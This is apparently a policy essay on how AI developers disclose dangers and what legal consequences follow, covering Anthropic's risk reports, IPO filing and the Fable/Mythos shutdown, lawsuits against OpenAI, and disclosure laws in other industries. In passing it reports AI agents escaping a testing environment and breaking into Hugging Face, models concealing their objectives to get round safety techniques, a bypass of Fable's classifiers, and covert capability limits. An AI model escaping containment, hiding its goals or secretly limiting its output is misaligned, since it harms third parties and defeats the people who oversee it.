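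METR found a similar difference in the part of the report about AI research. In the public version, Anthropic reported a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold set in the February policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

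In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

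The cost of safeguards cannot explain why the two versions differed, since crossing the threshold would have had the same consequences whichever version people read. The difference is consistent with worry about how outsiders would react, but it is weak evidence of that worry, because the public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate and omitted mainly the uncertainty. A careless editor could have dropped the qualification. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep competitors from learning exactly how much AI was speeding up its work.

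It gave that last reason for a larger set of omissions. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given the evaluators test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training runs and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

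Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the details were commercially sensitive. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this reason without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on METR's own judgement "much more than would be ideal".

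The redactions partly support Anthropic's explanation. A company that mainly feared admitting danger would want to hide the conclusions about risk, but METR was free to publish its main ones, including the unwelcome one about the early warning threshold. Anthropic removed evidence about how its research works, which competitors would value. The redactions could still hide something embarrassing, and outsiders have no way to check.

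On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed the required speed-up from current models. Its policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the company could declare the threshold met without admitting that any model it was selling had crossed it.

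Anthropic declared that a threshold had been crossed once doing so no longer threatened a pause, roughly as Karnofsky had predicted. The evidence for his prediction is weaker because other things had changed too. Anthropic's models had improved considerably since February, METR had just said publicly that an earlier crossing was plausible, and a company about to sell shares can be sued for omitting important information.

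### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law gives a company an unusually strong reason to disclose its dangers. When a company first sells shares to the American public, investors can sue it if the registration statement leaves out an important fact, without having to prove that it meant to mislead them. A clear warning makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told. Drug makers similarly have a reason to list every side effect they can think of.

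The filing that Anthropic made on 26 October 2026 is long even by these standards. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that its section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing Meta made when it went public. In it Anthropic acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Nolan describes several more specific warnings:

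- Increasingly autonomous models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".
- Because models write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its research, including research on safety, a misaligned model could undermine that work or the training of later models.
- Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result".
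- The insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

A plaintiff could use some of these passages. After an accident, Anthropic would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen a model concealing its objectives. The company evidently accepted that risk, or thought that leaving the warnings out would do it more harm.

Anthropic also warned investors that its safety positions could provoke a backlash. Stanciuc reports that the company said it might face investigations, enforcement that competitors in a similar position would not face, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also listed its existing disputes with the government, including one with the Pentagon. Even so, it told investors that it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

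Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. In his view, it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This supports Mowshowitz's view, since few readers would infer odds that high from the filing's statement that the technology "could" pose such a risk.

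The risk section's great length is compatible with this reading, because a company can bury a danger among dozens of lesser ones, and a long warning can still omit what matters most, as Phenergan's label did. The State of AI, a news site, argues instead that the filing deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings, which had set the company apart from competitors while risking little. That is fair as far as legal exposure goes, but the threat of a lawsuit pushes companies to mention a risk more than it pushes them to describe its true size.

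Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down how much it would be willing to pay for safety. Investors may dislike expensive precautions whether or not they see them as a sign of danger. As with the old policy's pause, cost explains the company's caution about as well as fear of seeming to admit danger does.

A company can break the law by describing a known problem as a mere possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100m to settle a charge that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a reason to update the prospectus once the company concluded that it had met its threshold for AI research. The legal risk is somewhat lower for statements in a system card or a voluntary Risk Report, at least for a company whose shares the public can't yet buy.

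### Safeguards that nobody adopted

All of these documents describe what a developer found, did or expected. Suppose an engineer proposes a new filter for questions about viruses, and a lawyer objects that adding it would make last year's model look unsafe. If the company drops the idea, its system card will describe the filters it has, and readers cannot know that anyone proposed another. If the company decides against a test for the same reason, there will be no result to publish or redact.

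Companies rarely explain even the omissions that readers can see. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with a reference to cyberattacks, and gave no reason. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is a sensible guess, but the text would look the same if Anthropic had dropped them because of cost or for fear of seeming to admit danger.

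Anthropic's Risk Reports partly fill this gap. The company has committed to discussing where its safeguards fall short of those it recommends for the whole industry, so readers should at least be able to see which of those it has not adopted. They still have to rely on the company's own explanation for each shortfall, and the comparison leaves out any safeguard it never thought to recommend.

METR spent eleven weeks examining records and interviewing Anthropic's researchers to learn how fast the company was improving its models. With similar access, an evaluator could ask which safeguards staff had proposed, which ones managers had rejected and what reasons they gave at the time. But Anthropic was free to decline individual requests, and a company would probably be least willing to hand over its lawyers' advice, which is where Liggett's reasons for abandoning XA were recorded.

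## What followed when AI developers acknowledged danger

Outsiders rarely learn which safeguards an AI developer rejected, but they can see what happened to developers that openly called their models dangerous. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to shut down two models whose risks it had publicised. In November, California cited OpenAI's warnings in a lawsuit. In both cases, the authorities mainly complained that safeguards had failed or were missing, not that the developers had been open about the danger.

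### From a restricted release to a shutdown

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

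The first official reaction was to ask for more access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) describes a White House meeting ten days after the announcement, as the administration sought wider use of Mythos. At the time, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the dispute was over those limits, not an admitted danger. By the end of April, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's label, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

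Officials were less happy about other people having it. They opposed a plan to add about 70 companies. Anthropic later showed them a list of 111 more organisations, which they approved, and then told them about roughly 50 others. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access when asked, and the administration held off on the export controls it had been considering. (The company that press reports named has denied any such link.)

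On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, which stayed restricted, but had classifiers that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of these safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials.

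The next afternoon, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it not to let any foreign national use them without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

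On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

### Why the government acted

The government issued the order two months after the restricted release in April and three days after Anthropic made a version of the model available to everyone, which suggests that the restricted release did not provoke it. Officials also complained that Anthropic was too relaxed. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and a senior official blamed its "recklessness" in an interview with Fox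 Business. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix the problem.

Amazon's finding explains the timing much better, but not why the government reacted so strongly. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Yet the government restricted no other company's models. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set.

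This answer suggests that the acknowledged danger mattered. A gap in an ordinary model's safeguards may be a small problem, but the same gap is more alarming if the developer has said that the model is fit for general use only because of its safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release". A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that the administration will take a tough stance when a company that leads the debate on AI safety seems slow to deal with a safety problem.

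The declaration also made Anthropic's defence harder. The company had spent two months explaining why models of this class were dangerous, then had hours to persuade officials that one particular bypass was harmless. Its reassurance seemed to contradict its earlier warnings, the reverse of Toyota's problem with its pedals.

Still, officials had information about the model beyond Anthropic's publicity. They had discussed the model with the company for months, and the government tests advanced models itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. If that is right, saying less in public would not have helped Anthropic much unless it had also hidden the model's abilities from the government. No competitor had a model that officials considered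 equally capable, so the episode doesn't show whether the order was a penalty for admitting a danger or a response to the danger itself.

Political conflict is the hardest explanation to rule out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part, but officials have an obvious reason to deny this. *The Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release, partly because of the telecommunications company. Kessler acknowledged that other agencies had not conducted a review, and said none was required. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), one source suggested that a change of attitude might settle the matter if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak. It would be odd to accept that if the models were a serious threat.

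But revenge alone does not easily explain why the administration tried in April to use Mythos, or why it lifted the order so quickly. Most likely, Amazon's report triggered the order, earlier quarrels had left officials with little patience, and Anthropic's description of its own model helped turn a modest flaw into a national security matter.

The order did not visibly deter developers from acknowledging danger. Anthropic raised its published risk ratings in August, and OpenAI made its declaration about Astra in September. Hiding a danger from officials may have become riskier than announcing it. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing the government their models before release.

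### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes, restore money people lost and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Its allegations have not been tested at trial.

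The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the attack sound predictable largely by citing what OpenAI had said and done about safety, as the table shows.

| What OpenAI said or did, according to the complaint | What California alleges it shows |
|---|---|
| Warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | OpenAI knew of the danger |
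| Put safeguards on the models it released | OpenAI knew how its models could behave, but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" in testing |
| Assured the public that it tested models securely and monitored them | The assurances misled people, because OpenAI did not follow its own policies |
| Told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The Hugging Face attack was not an isolated incident |
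| Answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages | OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation |

Of these AI cases, the one in the second row comes closest to the machine guard example, because California treats a precaution on one product as evidence that the company knew the danger of another. The safeguards were in place before the attack, so a rule like Rule 407 would not stop a jury from hearing about them. The company's knowledge could matter a good deal. When California sued paint makers for public nuisance over lead paint, an appeals court required proof that they knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint.

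But the safeguards on OpenAI's released models hurt it only because it allegedly left them off in testing. If it had used them in both places, the comparison would have helped its defence. Leaving them off the released models too would have replaced California's argument with a stronger one, since many more people use those models. Even without the public warnings, the state could try to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. In its complaint, it alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the testing environment.

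OpenAI's assurances probably did it more legal damage than its warnings. A company that warns that its models are dangerous and then has an accident has at least told the truth about the risk. California's deception claim depends on OpenAI having said that it had the danger under control.

The figure of 80 incidents gives companies the clearest reason to fear disclosure. OpenAI gave it to the state's investigators, and the complaint cites it within the first few pages as something the company "recently admitted". But the state attacks OpenAI just as hard for withholding the details, and suggests that because they are missing, the known attacks may be only a small part of the total. Once an investigation has started, a vague answer can be worse for a company than either silence or a full answer.

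OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. It said in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. Defendants usually want to keep evidence of later safeguards like these from a jury, but OpenAI evidently thought that publicizing them would do it more good than harm, at least with the public.

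### Florida and the private lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted, and that OpenAI sold it "despite knowing the danger". California uses OpenAI's warnings against it, but the opening pages of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) focus more on the company's reassurances. Florida cites advertisements aimed at families and OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", and objects that other advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. More conspicuous warnings would have helped OpenAI answer this part of the case.

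Florida's complaint begins by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls and responding, "Not so." OpenAI had introduced those controls after the injury alleged in an earlier lawsuit. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and asked the court to order parental controls, among other things. OpenAI announced such controls within days and introduced them in September. Less than a year later, Florida cited the company's description of them as evidence of deception.

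OpenAI has also cited its safeguards to defend itself. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it denied causing their son's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting round its protections. This resembles the argument that a developer with safeguards can blame a user who defeats them, though a jury may ask why a teenager could defeat them so easily.

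In another case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, over the death of her 14-year-old son in February 2024. Her complaint noted that the company had raised the app's age rating to 17 that July, five months after his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the new rating proved.

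### What safeguards cost with customers

Nobody seems to have published figures that isolate a safeguard's effect on an AI model's sales. The available evidence is mostly complaints and the changes developers made in response.

Fable's classifiers are the best-documented example. In the launch post, Anthropic said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The effect varied widely between customers because the company was sending most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. A biologist could lose much of what made Fable worth paying for, while an accountant might never notice. Three days later, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. The classifier it added to satisfy the government then flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Customers were annoyed that the product was less useful, but that doesn't mean they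 concluded it was dangerous.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days so that it could study attacks on the safeguards. This affected businesses that did not want their data stored at all. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become closely linked. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that in September the company introduced an alternative for businesses, which it said could protect them as effectively as storing nothing. Anthropic probably did this because customers cared about the storage of their data.

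Hiding a precaution did not work well either. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". In the worked example from economics, a hidden safeguard was the most profitable choice, but the example assumed customers would never find it. Programmers who test a model every day may well find a hidden limit, and they may resent the secrecy more than the limit itself.

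There is little sign that customers switched because a developer had called its model dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models, but this followed a dispute between the two over military use. In July, Anthropic abandoned a plan to drop Fable from its subscriptions. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), explained the change in terms of price and value for money, attributing it mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

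The shutdown gave customers a better reason to hesitate. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their systems relied on the two models and to prepare for similar controls on other models. A bank might choose another supplier because a model could suddenly become unavailable, even if the bank thought the model was safe. The developer would lose a customer, but the cause would be regulation.

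### Does talk of danger sell?

Some critics think that developers exaggerate danger because it is good for business. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its competitors. Girnus thought that Anthropic itself had supplied the legal case for the export order "and called it a brand". On this view, a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also saying that the model is extremely good.

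The response to Mythos Preview fits this view to some extent. Foreign governments and businesses clamoured for access, and the White House wanted it too, despite the Pentagon's label. After their free credits ran out, partners were to pay two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable. In May, about a month after the restricted release, investors valued the company at $965bn. They had many other reasons for that valuation, but the warnings had clearly not deterred them.

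The danger was real, however. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers have since fixed it. Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, wrote on the day of the announcement that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me". A Bloomberg editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), called the process "public-spirited". Sacks himself later defended the export order by saying that Anthropic was taking the risk too lightly. The order is hard to defend if the danger was mostly advertising, though one can consistently think that a company exaggerates distant dangers and neglects a present one.

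A true warning can still be good publicity, so Anthropic's sincerity is better judged by whether its precautions hurt its business. The restricted release is a poor test because, although it delayed sales to the public, Anthropic was short of computing capacity and might have struggled to serve everyone anyway. The 30-day storage rule is better evidence of sincerity, since it saved no computing power and irritated business customers that the company badly wanted.

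The marketing argument also works for only some admissions. A developer may gain customers by saying that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous, but it is unlikely to gain any by disclosing that its filter had a gap for eleven months or that it lost control of its agents 80 times. OpenAI publicly announced Astra's dangerous abilities, while California says it had to fight for details of the incidents. If that is true, OpenAI acted roughly as we would expect of a company that advertises its models' power but is reluctant to admit failures. Declarations about thresholds may therefore make developers look more candid than they are.

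### Did the more open developers fare worse?

Anthropic fared worse than its competitors in one narrow comparison. Other companies' models could reproduce what Amazon had found in Fable, but the government restricted only models from Anthropic, which had described them as a new kind of threat. The restrictions lasted 18 days, but nobody could have known on 12 June how long they would last, and Anthropic was about to sell shares.

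The lawsuits against OpenAI are weaker evidence. OpenAI has disclosed more than most developers, but California sued it after a cyberattack, and Florida sued it after alleged deaths and injuries. Developers that said less about danger were also sued or investigated. Character.AI had published far less about the risks of its models when Garcia sued, and in January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Investigators in these cases seem to have started with the harm and looked for safety statements afterwards.

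Simply counting which developers got into trouble would be misleading, because those with the strongest models and the most users tend to publish more about danger but also have more accidents and attract more attention from officials. A fair test would compare two developers with similar models and similar incidents, where only one developer had warned the public beforehand.

The lawsuits give developers more reason to cut back on safety promises than on warnings. OpenAI's warnings may help California prove what the company knew, but most of the deception claims in both states rest on OpenAI's assurances that it had made its products safe. A developer could respond by keeping its promises, or by making vaguer ones that are harder for outsiders to hold it to.

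## How legal protection for disclosure worked in other industries

AI developers have little legal protection against having their disclosures used against them. In other industries, lawmakers have tried to encourage candour by cutting penalties, keeping documents out of court, or having someone other than the regulator collect reports. Polluters mostly used these protections to disclose minor violations, and laws protecting doctors' apologies may have led to more lawsuits. Hospitals and pilots have filed many confidential reports, but nobody has reliably measured how much safer this made patients or passengers.

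### Lower penalties for polluters

Companies often have to check their own compliance with pollution rules. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at its Texas plants. Such self-audits can backfire. When the brewer Coors told Colorado about violations it had found by examining its own air pollution, the state sought more than $1m (Pfaff and Sanchirico, *Environmental Self-Auditing*, 2000).

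Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993, and 21 states had one by 2000. These laws stop regulators and plaintiffs from obtaining a company's review of its own compliance or using it in court. Most of these states also gave companies some immunity from penalties if they reported and corrected violations.

The EPA thought the state laws too secretive, and in 1995 it instead offered companies lower penalties for reporting their own violations. An EPA penalty has one part for the gravity of the violation and another that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule. The EPA waives the gravity part if a company finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it, usually within 60 days, and meets several other conditions. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way gets a 75% reduction in that part. The EPA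 can still collect the company's gains, and the offer excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

### What companies disclosed

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under this policy from 1994 to 1999 with more than 20,000 from the EPA's ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of the others. The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Before any reduction, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases and about $527,000 in its court cases.

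This is roughly what we would expect if companies were afraid of being sued over serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that a company that reports a missing form and then files it usually gives private plaintiffs nothing to sue over. Reporting an illegal discharge into a river may give them a good case. But missing forms may also be cheaper to find, and some companies may have confessed to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones.

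The way the EPA reduces fines could also lead companies to disclose mostly paperwork violations, even if they had no fear of lawsuits. When a company reports its own violation, the EPA can waive the part of the fine that is for gravity, but the company still pays the part based on what it saved by breaking the rule. Failing to file a form saves very little, so almost all of the fine is for gravity (98% in GTE's case). Doing without pollution equipment saves much more. Suppose a violation carries a $100,000 fine and the company thinks the EPA has a 20% chance of finding it, so the expected cost of staying silent is $20,000. If $90,000 of the fine is for gravity, reporting costs $10,000, so the company reports. If only $50,000 is for gravity, reporting costs $50,000, so the company stays silent.

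The figures also leave out companies that audited themselves and fixed what they found without telling anyone. That may be good for the environment, but companies that don't disclose their violations don't qualify for the EPA's penalty reduction.

More recent disclosures look similar. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports about 545 a year through the EPA's online system, more than half of them under the emergency-planning law that GTE had broken. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* reports that in 2022 the EPA's inspector general found the agency lacked adequate controls for spotting disclosures that involved crimes or imminent hazards.

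### Whether compliance improved

In *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, Stafford (2005) studied compliance itself, using records from 1992 to 2001 for about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed hazardous waste. The table gives the estimates for a typical facility. Each row adds one policy to those above it.

| Policy added | Chance of an inspection in a year | Chance of a violation |
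|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| EPA penalty reductions | 31% | 18% |
| State audit privilege | 28% | 15% |
| State immunity for violations found in audits | 32% | 16% |
| State leniency for disclosure, usually without an audit | 22% | 12% |

The state privileges and leniency laws had statistically significant effects, but the federal policy did not in most regions. The result for privileges is the most useful here because a privilege protects the audit without reducing the penalty, so it comes close to isolating whether fear of creating evidence makes companies less careful. Violations fell even though inspections became less frequent, and Stafford suggests that companies were finding and correcting problems before they became violations.

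Only five states had a privilege without immunity, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Many states also passed their laws within a few years of each other, so a general improvement in compliance could look like an effect of the laws. And the records cover only violations that inspectors found. Even so, this evidence is better than any produced for Rule 407, and it suggests that protecting information can lead companies to take more precautions. However, these precautions were inside plants, where customers would rarely see them.

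Penalty reductions can also make companies less careful. Suppose a plant can prevent violations by spending $40,000 a year on maintenance. Without the maintenance, it has a 50% chance of a violation, and inspectors would catch half of these violations and fine the plant $200,000 for each. Skipping the maintenance would cost the plant an average of $50,000 in fines, so it does the maintenance. Now suppose the plant can instead spend $20,000 on an audit and pay only $20,000 in penalties and repairs for any violation it reports. Skipping the maintenance now costs an average of $30,000, so the plant skips it. This can happen in Stafford's model, and Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find more generally that discounts for self-reporting can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable.

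### The threat of inspection

Companies may need to fear getting caught before they accept an offer of leniency. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Stafford's later study of hazardous waste, *Should you turn yourself in?*, also found more disclosure among frequently inspected facilities.

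Paul Stretesky found no such effect in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, which compared 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 that had not used the policy but had been caught breaking the law. The comparison group may explain the difference. Companies that regulators have caught have probably had plenty of inspections too, which could hide the effect of inspections on disclosure.

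Disclosure can make regulators more suspicious. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a former EPA attorney recalled that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector was less suspicious of companies that disclosed, but another thought that a facility that had made one mistake was probably making others, which is the kind of conclusion TEPCO's managers had feared.

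On average, though, regulators inspected facilities less after the facilities disclosed violations. Toffel and Short also found that these facilities had fewer spills and other accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Both effects were clear only for facilities with good records. In Stafford's hazardous-waste data, by contrast, inspections fell more for facilities with poor records. In the published version of the air-pollution study, Toffel and Short (2011) report that companies improved if they disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. But companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to improve.

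### Doctors' apologies

Doctors often hesitate to apologise for a mistake because a patient could use the apology in court. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) cites a survey of hospital risk managers in which 68% said they would include an apology when responding to a mistake, but only 33% would accept responsibility. By 2019, 39 states had laws that kept apologies out of malpractice trials. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, though Connecticut's also covers admissions of fault.

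Supporters of apology laws hoped that patients who received an apology would be less angry and less likely to sue. Ho and Liu found some support for this by comparing states before and after they passed the laws. Cases involving the most severe injuries settled about 20% faster under the laws, and payments in those cases fell by $58,000 to $73,000. Paid claims over minor injuries fell by 16% to 18%. Paid claims rose overall, which Ho and Liu attributed mainly to faster settlements. But their data contained only claims that ended in a payment, and most of the laws were less than ten years old.

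McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied state apology laws using records from a large insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The records included claims that ended without a payment. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors, claims were no more common, but they were 46% more likely to become lawsuits, and payments more than doubled, according to Newswise.

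McMichael explained the likely reason in an interview with Vanderbilt University (2017). Patients may learn from an apology about a mistake they would never have noticed, and although they can't use the apology in court, they can look for other evidence. Surgical patients are more likely to know already that something went wrong, which would explain why the laws had little effect on surgeons.

The newer study is more convincing about lawsuits because it includes unpaid claims, but its exact figures are uncertain because few doctors faced a claim. About 4% of roughly 9,000 doctors did so during the eight years, which is about 360 doctors before dividing them by state and type of practice. Both studies measured the effect of the laws without data on who apologised.

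Some hospitals have had better results by training staff to explain and apologise for mistakes. After the University of Michigan's health system introduced such a programme in 2001, average payments per case fell by 47%, and the time to settle fell from 20 months to six. Ho and Liu warn that hospitals that choose to start these programmes may be unusual, and may be making other reforms at the same time. Patients probably respond differently to an apology from a hospital that also offers fair compensation than to one they merely can't use in court.

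### Confidential reports from hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects a hospital's analysis of an error when the hospital sends it to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies reports from many hospitals and advises them on prevention. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain the analysis or use it in court, but they can still use the patient's medical records and question the staff. A criminal court can obtain the analysis in limited circumstances.

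In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the protection did not cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to produce. A hospital may therefore be unsure which documents it can keep confidential, much as a manufacturer can't be sure which state's rule on repairs will apply.

Most of the evidence on the legal privilege's effect comes from hospitals' opinions. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80% of those thought its feedback had helped prevent harm. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that patients suffered fewer injuries or that the hospitals would have shared less without the privilege.

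Fear of lawsuits may not be the main obstacle to reporting. The inspector general had earlier found that hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm suffered by Medicare patients in a sample from 2008. Staff usually left an event out because they didn't think of it as something they should report, and a legal privilege doesn't change that.

### How pilots report mistakes

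In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports.

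NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from aviation safety reports, send warnings to the FAA and others who can act on them, and publish anonymous reports. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives any fine or suspension as long as the person reported to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no recorded violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence get no protection, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

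The number of reports can't show whether flying has become safer. Suppose dangerous incidents fall from 1,000 a year to 800 while the share that people report rises from 10% to 20%. Reports would rise from 100 to 160 even though there were fewer incidents. Reports could also rise because there are more flights, because several people describe the same incident, or because pilots who expect to be caught want immunity. Toffel and Short cite congressional auditors, who found in 2004 that neither agency had a formal national programme for evaluating the system's effectiveness.

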